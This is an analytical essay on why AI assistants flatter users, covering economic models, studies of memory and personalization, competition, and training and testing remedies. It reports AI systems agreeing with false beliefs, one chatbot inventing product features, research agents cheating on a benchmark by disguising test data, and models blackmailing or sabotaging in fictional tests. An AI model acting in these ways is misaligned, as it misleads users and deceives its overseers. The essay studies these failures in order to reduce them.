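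Suppose the woman with the kitchen tool expects to sell 1,000 in the first year, while the assistant's evidence points to 200. The evidence is noisy, so an honest estimate lies between the two. Cheng and Reshidi define a model's precision as the fraction of the distance it should move from the user's expectation toward its evidence. If the company advertises a precision of 0.8, she would expect that evidence to produce an answer of 360. If the model's real precision in her field is 0.5, its honest answer is 600. A more reliable model gives an answer further from her expectation, so a weaker model can look more reliable by exaggerating.

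The company decides in training how the model turns its honest estimate, t, into the answer it gives, r, with both measured from the user's expectation. The user knows this policy, but not whether her answer comes from a model as precise as advertised. She checks the answer with probability α, and a check reveals the truth. The company then wants to minimise

L = D(Q, P) + D₀·E[α] + E[α·(r − t)²]/(2v).

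The first part measures how much the spread of the model's answers, Q, differs from the spread P that a model as good as advertised would produce. The second part is the loss from being checked even when the answer is honest, since a weaker model's answers tend to be further from the truth. The third is the extra loss from distortion, which a check tends to expose. Here v is the uncertainty about the truth that would remain after an answer from a model as good as advertised.

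The cost of checking an honest answer is

D₀ = ½(R − 1 − ln R),

where R is one minus the real precision, divided by one minus the advertised precision. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, R is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so D₀ is about 0.29. That is the average fall in the user's log odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model is as reliable as advertised. If she thought this as likely as not, a fall of that size would reduce her confidence from 50 to about 43 percent.

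If the user is equally likely to check every answer, the company can't affect the second part of the loss. Its best policy is to multiply each answer's distance from her expectation by the same factor. If she never checks, the factor is √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26, and the assistant predicts 494 sales instead of 600. Even if she checks every answer, the factor is 1.09 and the prediction is 563. In both cases, the assistant discourages her more than its evidence justifies, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

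But people may accept an answer they expected and look more closely at one that surprises them. Answers near the user's view then get fewer checks, which gives the company a reason to lean toward that view. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if this difference in checking is large enough, the company's best policy leans toward the user's view in at least some answers. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, their condition holds if the inventor checks fewer than about 19 percent of the answers that match her expectation and her rate of checking rises steeply enough toward 100 percent as answers move away from it.

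Sycophancy can be widespread even when the user checks much less. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the real precision is 0.3 and the advertised precision is 0.97. The user never checks an answer that exactly matches her view, and she checks at most a quarter of the others. The company does best by shifting about 85 percent of the model's estimates toward her view and exaggerating the rest, which are furthest from what she expected.

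Advertising better results can make flattery more common, because a check does more damage when the user expected near-perfection. Flattery disappears as the model's reliability on the user's topic approaches what the company advertises. It also disappears if the model becomes very unreliable there, because its honest estimates would then hardly differ from the user's own view, and the company would have to exaggerate to make it look well informed.

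Cheng and Reshidi contrast their model with Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 model, in which concern for reputation leads directly to agreement. In the older model, the source only names one of two possible outcomes. Suppose 80 percent of new gadgets fail, and users know this. A perfect adviser would predict failure 80 percent of the time. An honest adviser who is right 75 percent of the time, both for gadgets that fail and for those that succeed, would predict it only 65 percent of the time. The weaker adviser can look better by predicting failure more often, which is what users already expected. So the same company might have a reason to agree with what a user expects when she asks whether her product will fail, and to exaggerate when she asks how many she will sell.

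These are predictions from theory, with no data on how often people check answers. The theory also doesn't fit every case of sycophancy. The model predicts exaggeration when people don't check answers, and they can hardly check answers about spirituality. But Anthropic's classifier found more sycophancy in conversations about spirituality than in other personal guidance. Either users' taste for agreement matters more there, or such questions don't resemble numerical estimates. The model includes only one company, so it doesn't show whether a tenth competitor would make flattery worse than a second would.

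### One position for everyone, or one for each user

In the models of churches in earlier sections, each supplier has one position, which all its customers share. If n suppliers are evenly spaced around a circle with a circumference of 1, as churches are in Eswaran's model, each serves an arc of length 1/n centered on its own position. Its furthest customers are 1/(2n) away, and its average customer is 1/(4n) away. The average distance is 0.125 with two suppliers and 0.025 with ten.

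An assistant that adapts to each user can match that user's taste exactly, however few rivals it has, though its answers may still be far from the truth. In Eswaran's model, new churches diluted the message, but at first the added variety more than made up for it. If one assistant already suits every taste, new rivals add no variety and mainly compete for the same users.

Even without tailoring, more suppliers don't always bring more variety, because many companies build their products on the same few models. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms and two equally large groups of users, in which each model is scored on how well it suits users' preferences. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second. Another scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform adopts a different model, users choose the platform that suits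 them better, and the average score is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it because it has broader appeal, and the average falls to 0.84, so users are on average worse off by their own standards.

Newspapers are a case between the sermon and the assistant. A newspaper can slant its stories toward a particular group, but everybody who buys it reads the same stories. In Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), *The Market for News*, readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slanting. A reader's benefit from a newspaper is

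U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − price,

where u is the basic value of the news, s is the slant, n is the reported figure, which equals the true data plus the slant, and b is what the reader believes. The weights χ and φ measure how much she dislikes slant and how much she dislikes contradiction. When the two weights are equal, the report that pleases her most lies halfway between the data and her belief.

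Suppose the data suggest that a typical new kitchen gadget sells 300 units a year, but all the readers of trade magazines believe the figure is 500 and would most like to read 400. A single magazine would print 400, and so would two competing ones. Competition lowers the price of the magazines but doesn't make them more accurate. Accuracy here depends on what readers want, since even a monopoly would print 300 if they only wanted information.

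When readers disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant toward extreme positions. Suppose one newspaper prints a figure of 400 for optimists who expect 500, and another prints 200 for pessimists who expect 100. Each group gets a slanted report, but anyone who reads both can average the figures to get 300. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does.

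Tailoring removes this protection, as the example shows when two assistants replace the two magazines and each adapts to whoever is asking.

| Reader's belief | What she learns from both magazines | What she learns from both assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 and 200 | 400 and 400 |
| 100 | 400 and 200 | 200 and 200 |

The optimist may treat the second assistant's answer as independent confirmation, although both answers lean toward her belief. A second opinion helps her only if the second assistant has no information about what she hopes to hear, or doesn't adjust its answer to match. She could partly protect herself by asking without revealing her view, but the assistant may already have it stored from earlier conversations.

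Evidence suggests that real newspapers follow their readers. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the slant of American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. They then estimated which slant would be most profitable for each one. Readers clearly preferred news that matched their politics, and their preferences accounted for roughly 20 percent of the differences in slant between newspapers. The owner's identity explained far less, according to the working-paper version (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006).

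The other four fifths of the variation in slant comes from other sources, including measurement error. An assistant could follow its audience much more closely than a newspaper, which must choose one slant for thousands of readers and learns about them slowly. An assistant receives a message from each user before every answer.

### What assistants do with what they remember

Whether assistants lean toward each user depends on what they know about her and how they use it. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who brought a chatbot their usual questions for an AI and sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without those conversations as context, and measured how often each model avoided saying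 that the person asking had done something wrong.

The chatbots received background on the student either as the student's full conversation history or as a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student. Memory profiles raised agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversation history raised agreement by 25 percent, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither made a significant difference in GPT-5.1, so memory doesn't have to make an assistant more agreeable.

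Some of the increase had nothing to do with the individual student. When the researchers supplied invented conversations, agreement still rose by 15 percent in Llama 4 Scout and 9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long conversation of any kind may make some models more agreeable.

Political explanations gave clearer evidence of tailoring. Jain and colleagues had two models guess students' political views from their conversations and then explain political topics to them. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 percent. When a model guessed well, students rated its explanations as closer to their own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a 4-point scale, but there was no such increase when it guessed badly. This is consistent with the spatial model, in which a supplier has to know a customer's position to move to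 it.

The way an assistant stores information also affects its answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that reread a user's earlier chats with models that used a memory system, which extracts details from the chats and retrieves them later. Across three memory systems and five models, using memory led to more sycophancy than rereading the chats, and much of the increase came from the extraction step. One possible reason is that extraction keeps a user's opinion but drops the doubts and evidence that surrounded it. A note that the inventor "believes her tool will sell," for example, leaves out that she had no orders when she said so.

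Personalization affects different kinds of sycophancy differently. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found that seven used significantly more validating language about personal disputes when they had information about the user. But they were no more likely overall to accept the user's framing of the problem. In open-ended personal advice, personalized answers were again more validating, but they accepted the user's framing less often than unpersonalized answers did.

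That difference matters because kind language seems to affect decisions less than one-sided content does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic choices, the share of arguments supporting the user's initial leaning best predicted how an assistant influenced decisions, and flattery was the weakest of the three predictors compared. If personalization mostly adds warmth, it may do less harm than the figures for agreement suggest. Jain and colleagues' results are more worrying, because an assistant that avoids telling a user she was wrong has changed the substance of its advice.

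The two markets in this comparison would overlap if a church offered its members an assistant that answered questions about its teaching. Unlike a preacher giving a sermon, the assistant could tell a divorced woman that the church's teaching allows her to remarry, and tell her stricter brother that it does not. At least until they compared answers, the church could please both without choosing between the two doctrines.

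### When rivals keep one another honest

So far, competition has either encouraged pleasant answers or made little difference to them. There is also a serious argument that competition can protect users, even if no company aims to serve their interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who takes advice from several AI companies with different aims of their own. In one version of their model, each company first commits to how its assistant will behave. The user then works out which assistant would serve her best and chooses it.

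The main condition is that the companies' biases roughly cancel out. For every action a that the user might take and every state of the world y, there must be fixed weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user's gain is at most 2ε below what she would get with a perfectly aligned assistant. Here ε is the largest remaining mismatch between what the companies gain and what the user gains.

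Their example is a doctor who chooses between assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half of her patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.6. Both companies care about patients as much as she does, but each also gains 0.3 when she prescribes its own drug and loses 0.3 when she prescribes its rival's. The biases cancel exactly because the average of the two companies' payoffs equals the doctor's.

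| Advice the doctor follows | Doctor's payoff | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Always drug B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| The right drug for each patient | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If each assistant always recommends its sponsor's drug, the doctor gets 0.8 from either. Suppose she picks company A's assistant. Company B then receives only 0.5, but if its assistant recommends the right drug instead, she will switch to it and company B will receive 1.0. Company A can't win her back with biased advice, because nothing is better for her than getting the right drug every time. Each company would most like the doctor to follow its own biased advice, but it prefers that she get honest advice than follow its rival's biased advice.

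The argument is weaker when all the companies have the same bias. Suppose half of the people who ask about resigning to start a business should do so, and that for each person the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.6. Two assistant companies value each decision as much as the user does, but each also gains 0.5 whenever someone resigns, because new business owners use assistants more. If both assistants encourage everyone to resign, each company's average payoff is 1.3, and if everyone gets accurate advice, it is 1.25. Neither company has a reason to offer accurate advice first, and users get an average of 0.8 instead of 1.

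This example follows Collina and colleagues in assuming that a company's payoff depends on what users do, not on which assistant they choose. Real companies also earn money from each user they win. If winning a user were worth another 0.1, a company without users could raise its payoff from 1.3 to 1.35 by offering accurate advice. Competition for users can therefore help even when companies share a bias, if users choose the assistant that really serves them best.

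To test whether biases tend to cancel, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films and judge ethical scenarios under 100 variations of the same instructions. The best weighted combination of the resulting raters had about 71 percent less error than the best single rater for films, and about 52 percent less for ethics. In simulated markets of up to six companies, the user usually gained substantially when a second company joined the first.

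But rewording the same instructions mostly produces scattered errors, which are the easiest kind to cancel. Companies are more likely to share the error of flattery. The models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey all leaned toward the user, so averaging their answers won't produce a balanced one. That doesn't prove that the companies' interests coincide in the same way, but it makes rivalry less likely to cancel flattery than to cancel a preference for one company's drugs.

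The model also assumes that the user can work out how much each assistant would really benefit her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this demands a lot of people, who would have to use every assistant optimally and draw the right conclusions from its answers. The assumption is especially doubtful for comforting beliefs. If the inventor chooses the assistant that makes her feel most confident, companies win her by being more encouraging than their rivals, so the competition that made the drug companies honest works against her.

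Whether tailoring is good or bad also depends on whether the companies' biases cancel out. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the model to many users who want different things. A company that must offer everyone the same assistant may withhold useful information because it dislikes what some users would do with it. They construct a case where every company does this and users learn essentially nothing. When companies can tailor their assistants, they compete for each user separately. If their biases cancel out for each user, every user does nearly as well as she would with an assistant designed for her benefit and given all the companies' information.

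They compare this to a classic result about prices. When rival shops can offer each customer her own price, they undercut one another until she pays little more than the goods cost the shop. Personalized advice would work the same way if users could recognize good advice as easily as a low price.

Users are most likely to learn which assistant is more accurate when they ask a question often and soon see the results. If the inventor asks two assistants every week how many tools to make, she will know within a few months which one forecasts better. But she will probably decide only once whether to resign, and by the time she knows which assistant was right, she will no longer need the advice.

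## Changing what training rewards

Competition rewards accurate advice only where users can recognise it. Elsewhere, a developer that wants a candid assistant has to change how it trains and tests the model. It can correct the reward, collect ratings later, train on different examples or hold back a model that fails a test.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is meant to prevent training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than the base model did, while otherwise keeping the result as close as possible to that of ordinary preference training.

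The size of the penalty follows from the formula for the trained model. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β·r) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by a further e^(−βλ). Agreement therefore stays where it started if

e^(−βλ) · m₁/m₀ = 1, which gives λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀).

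If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

This is also the smallest correction that works. Shapira and colleagues define the distance between two models as their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One part of the divergence here depends on the total share of agreeing answers, and the other on how probable each answer is relative to others of its kind. Only the total share has to change. A uniform penalty lowers it without changing the relative probabilities, and the formula ensures that it falls no further than necessary.

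In the example of the inventor who thinks her patent proves demand, raters prefer agreement 60 percent of the time, so every agreeing answer scores 0.405 higher than a correction. The penalty is therefore 0.405 at any strength of training. At β = 5, this penalty keeps agreement at 30 percent, when it would otherwise rise to 77 percent. With half the penalty, agreement would rise to 54 percent.

When agreeing answers vary in quality, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier case where a tenth of the agreeing answers were clumsy, a penalty is needed even though agreement had the lower average reward. Under the formula, the penalty rises from 0.30 at β = 1 to 0.38 at β = 5, because stronger training favours the smooth flattery more.

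To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which user beliefs are false and which answers agree with them. Identifying false beliefs is feasible for patents and muscle tissue, where someone can look up the answer. It is much harder for the question the inventor cares about most, whether her tool will sell, because nobody knows yet.

To detect agreeing answers, Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading a signal from the model's internal activity. They warn that any detector will make mistakes, and that training against it may exploit them. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the belief only by leaving out the evidence against it. At β = 5, the penalty of 0.405 still limits the answers the detector catches, but the ones it misses grow from 6 to 33 percent of all answers.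 Total agreement reaches 50 percent, and the detector misses most of it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not work on new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore offer a version with one penalty for all false beliefs, which stops agreement from rising on average. Agreement can still rise on some questions if it falls on others. Suppose raters favour agreement 60 percent of the time on half the questions and correction 60 percent of the time on the other half. At β = 5, a single penalty of about 0.17 keeps average agreement at 30 percent, but agreement is 58 percent on the first half and 2 percent on the second.

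Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the result to pick the best of several answers. The penalty is designed only to prevent an increase in sycophancy. In the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, so the penalty would leave it in place. A developer could set a larger penalty, but would then give up the guarantee of changing as little as possible.

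### Ratings that come after the consequences

Another remedy is to ask people to rate advice once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the consequences so that raters don't have to wait for them.

The main experiment simulates a shop staffed by a chatbot. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. Another language model plays the customer, makes the choice, and then judges which of two conversations gave better service. It judges immediately in ordinary training, but in hindsight training it first learns whether the product it bought had the feature.

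The customer's real benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. When Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, this model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

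They then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained each way. The ratings below are out of 5, and the regret rate is based on whether buyers would return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

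The first row shows that an immediate rating can reveal little, because people liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

Hindsight works because the simulator doesn't rely on the assistant's claims to decide what happens. A rater who has to guess the future relies partly on those claims, so an assistant can raise its rating by raising her hopes. The simulator may be wrong about how good a television is, but the assistant can't improve the simulated picture quality by flattering the customer.

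For the inventor, suppose raters who judge immediately prefer an encouraging answer to a cautious one 60 percent of the time. Other ratings are made after a simulation of her next year, in which the tool fails in nine runs out of ten. If raters choose the encouraging answer 20 percent of the time after a failure and 80 percent after a success, that answer wins 26 percent of comparisons, and its reward advantage falls from +0.405 to −1.05. A developer that mixes the two kinds of rating would still reward encouragement if immediate ratings carried more than about 72 percent of the weight. An over-optimistic simulator could also undo the benefit. If it gave the tool a 60 percent chance of success, the encouraging answer would win 56 percent of comparisons even with hindsight.

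Some consequences are never observed. Shoppers in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't learn that they had missed a good product. If training works the same way, it may not penalize a chatbot for talking people out of good decisions. Questions about spirituality are harder still, because a simulator would have to assume the doctrine is true or false to produce an outcome. Feedback from real users doesn't always reveal the harm either. In Sharma and colleagues' data from Claude, people who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve of the conversations.

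The effect on sycophancy was small. Liang and colleagues trained the model only on shopping, and its sycophancy score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.685 to 0.667. Training on immediate ratings instead raised the score to 0.700. The method reduced the model's invention of product features more than its tendency to agree with people.

Anderson and colleagues would rather measure real outcomes, even if they take a long time to appear. They propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose among a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to justify its objections, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's choices, but it may miss those who most need the coach, because someone who is sure of her plan has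 little reason to pick it.

### Training on examples and on reasons

Developers can also train a model on examples of candour. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues did this with simple artificial examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, but the right answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The model therefore learns to ignore the opinion.

That idea still dominates. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, in small open models. In each run, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor and shared their results. The sycophancy runs used Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. In 98 percent of the methods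 the agents proposed for sycophancy, the model wrote its own non-sycophantic answers and then trained on them, an approach that builds on Wei's.

Chen and colleagues scored the agents by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed. They combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60 percent of the gap on one and nothing on another scored zero. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw, in which users push back over several turns, and it worked on a larger model.

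As a side effect, the best method for each of the ten problems left models worse at following exact instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In its reasoning, one agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test and vary the wording enough to pass the result off as general training data. None of the best methods involved cheating.

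In a trial closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, a set of about 2,400 examples brought the early version's score on an automated audit of all ten problems to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The researchers did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

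Training examples may work better when they include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The original Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them. The table shows the results of training on different examples. A token is a word or part of a word.

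| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant behaves well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice in the last row worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about situations like those in the test, and the model trained on the advice also did best on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's principles, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

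Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one test. The principles come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training.

The advice examples look relevant to the inventor because they show an assistant giving frank advice that may be unwelcome. But Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and sabotage, not flattery, and a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may still praise a bad business plan.

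Researchers disagree about how far such training carries over, even for the behaviour it targets. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The two scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic found that the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so each result could be right for the setup it tested.

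In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, whose researchers had reported the encouraging results seven months earlier. Anthropic's figures for sycophancy in real conversations, quoted by Willison, fit this judgement. The model flattered people much more often about spirituality than about personal matters in general, so it had not learned to be equally candid on every subject.

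### Tests that can stop a release

A developer can also check the finished model and refuse to release it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as it does other safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI had also promised to expand its evaluations and let more users try models before release. The users who tried the flattering update seemed to like it, so more user testing would not have helped much by itself. A blocking rule matters most when it can stop the release of a model that users like.

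The test has to cover the product as people will use it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A test of the model without that message could have missed them. The test also has to include memory, which made several assistants more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' study, and long arguments, in which models often abandon a correct initial answer.

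The test also has to include enough questions to detect a small change. Suppose the current model flatters users on 10 percent of test questions and an update raises this to 15 percent. If each model answers 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, so the company could easily dismiss the increase as noise. With 2,000 questions the margin is about 2 points, and the increase is clear. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their instruction-following test, which could reliably rule out only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

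A test loses its value if the developer trains on it. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like those in the blackmail test. The model hardly ever failed that test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. The training had made the problem harder to detect without removing it. A company that rewards its assistant for passing a sycophancy test therefore needs a second test, with different questions, to decide whether to release it.

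### Correcting too much

An assistant can also err in the other direction, by contradicting users who are right or becoming so cold that people stop listening. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming, and again when it became cold.

The agreement penalty can easily cause the first problem. Suppose the base model agrees with 30 percent of users' false claims and 90 percent of their true ones, raters prefer agreement 60 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false, and β is 5. The developer can penalise either all agreement or only agreement with claims it knows to be false.

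| Penalty | Agrees with users who are wrong | Fails to agree with users who are right | All errors, if 80% of users are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 1.4% | 16.5% |
| 0.405 on all agreement | 30.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.81 on all agreement | 5.3% | 45.8% | 37.7% |
| 0.81 on agreement with false claims | 5.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Doubling the general penalty nearly eliminates agreement with false beliefs, but it more than doubles total errors because most users in the example are right. On a benchmark that contained only false claims, this model would be one of the two best in the table.

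A general penalty makes the model disagree more often without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. In each of the first three rows, the odds that it agrees are 21 times higher for a true claim than for a false one. That ratio improves only in the last row, where the developer must know which claims are false.

To catch both errors, a tester can ask each question twice, once with a true belief attached and once with a false one, and subtract the rate of agreement with false beliefs from the rate with true ones. A model that always agrees scores zero, as does one that never agrees. The four rows above score 22, 60, 49 and 93. In tests of whether a model keeps its answer under pressure, half the objections should likewise be correct, because a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get full marks. Chen and colleagues similarly designed their scoring so that a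 model couldn't improve by always refusing, hedging or rejecting claims.

Coldness should be measured separately. A tester can hold the content of an answer fixed, vary the tone and ask people which version they would take seriously. In principle, the penalty depends only on whether an answer endorses the belief, but a detector might learn that warm answers usually agree, and training would then remove the warmth along with the agreement. Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, as saying that a hard truth "shouldn't be harsh and mean" and can be a way of caring for someone. The inventor in the first example can be told the truth kindly, since the supported answer was as friendly as the flattering one.

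### What has worked outside the laboratory

The evidence for the remedies aimed most directly at agreement comes from small models. Liang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the agents' work on sycophancy used one with 2 billion. Chen and colleagues ran a commercial-scale trial on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but it covered sycophancy together with nine other problems, and the resulting model was experimental.

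Training on principles and reasons has the best record in deployed products. Anthropic has used it for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never attempted blackmail in the blackmail tests. But several other parts of the training changed at the same time, and the published tests did not measure flattery. Anthropic's figures from real conversations do measure it, but they cover Claude at only one point in time and include no comparison with a model trained differently.

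Some current models did very well on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. To find out whether a particular remedy was responsible, a company would have to release two versions of an assistant that differed only in that remedy and count both kinds of error among the users of each.

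## Changing who pays, who decides and who checks

A company that has trained a candid assistant can retrain it to be less candid as soon as users begin to leave. Institutional remedies try to change the company's reasons for doing so by altering where its money comes from, who makes the final decisions about its models, who inspects them and what the law permits. Churches have had versions of most of these arrangements for centuries, but the evidence from AI companies is recent and limited.

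### What each source of revenue rewards

Suppose the woman who invented a kitchen tool exchanges 200 messages a month with a candid assistant but would exchange 300 with a flattering one because she enjoys it more. Each reply costs the company half a cent. These numbers are invented.

| How the company earns money | Monthly result, candid assistant | Monthly result, flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
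| 1 cent per message, from advertisers or from her | $1.00 profit | $1.50 profit |
| $20 subscription | $19.00 profit | $18.50 profit |
| Fixed grant that doesn't depend on use | $1.00 of the grant spent | $1.50 of the grant spent |

With advertising or a fee per message, the company earns more when flattery prolongs conversations, even if the user would never consider another assistant. With a subscription, longer conversations cost the company money, so flattery is profitable only if it raises the number of subscribers by more than 2.7 percent. The incentive to flatter then comes from the risk that users will cancel. Users in the experiments disliked assistants that were much less flattering than current ones but didn't clearly want more flattery, so subscriptions might keep flattery from growing without reducing it much.

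Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list commercial incentives among the possible causes of harm from chatbots that act as friends or partners. They cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement, but they present these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

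OpenAI promises to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers. That may stop an advertiser from buying a recommendation, but it doesn't remove the incentive to prolong conversations. Because OpenAI sells plans with and without ads, it could measure the effect of ad revenue by checking whether answers to the same questions become more flattering over time on the plans with ads.

Businesses that buy assistants for their staff have other reasons to care about accuracy. An inventor may decide only once whether to resign and start a business, but a bank that lends to small firms sees hundreds of business plans a year and later learns which ones failed. If its assistant praises bad plans, the bank loses money and has the records to find out why. But the buyer's interests can conflict with the user's. A shop that pays for a chatbot, for example, wants to sell televisions even if they lack the features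 its customers need.

According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and developers as of April 2026, and about 20 percent from its own chat product. If selling to businesses makes assistants more candid, Anthropic's models should defer to users less than models from companies that rely on advertising. But some of the developers who buy from Anthropic build consumer apps, and they face the same pressure to please users as any chat company.

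A recent comparison of models gives a rough check. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, with 32 prompts per claim that suggested different degrees of belief in it. Other AI models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. They did so by asking what someone with that attitude would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

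logit(c) = α + β · logit(v),

where v is the user's apparent belief, c is the belief the reply expresses, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The score is the average β multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, replies move about a fifth as far as the user's belief does.

The table gives the scores of six leading models. The last two columns apply the formula to a claim that a model would call 50 percent likely if the user had no opinion. They show what the model would tell a user who seems 90 percent sure.

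| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task | Told in conversation | Implied in a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 | 51% | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 | 54% | 60% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 | 59% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 | 65% | 82% |

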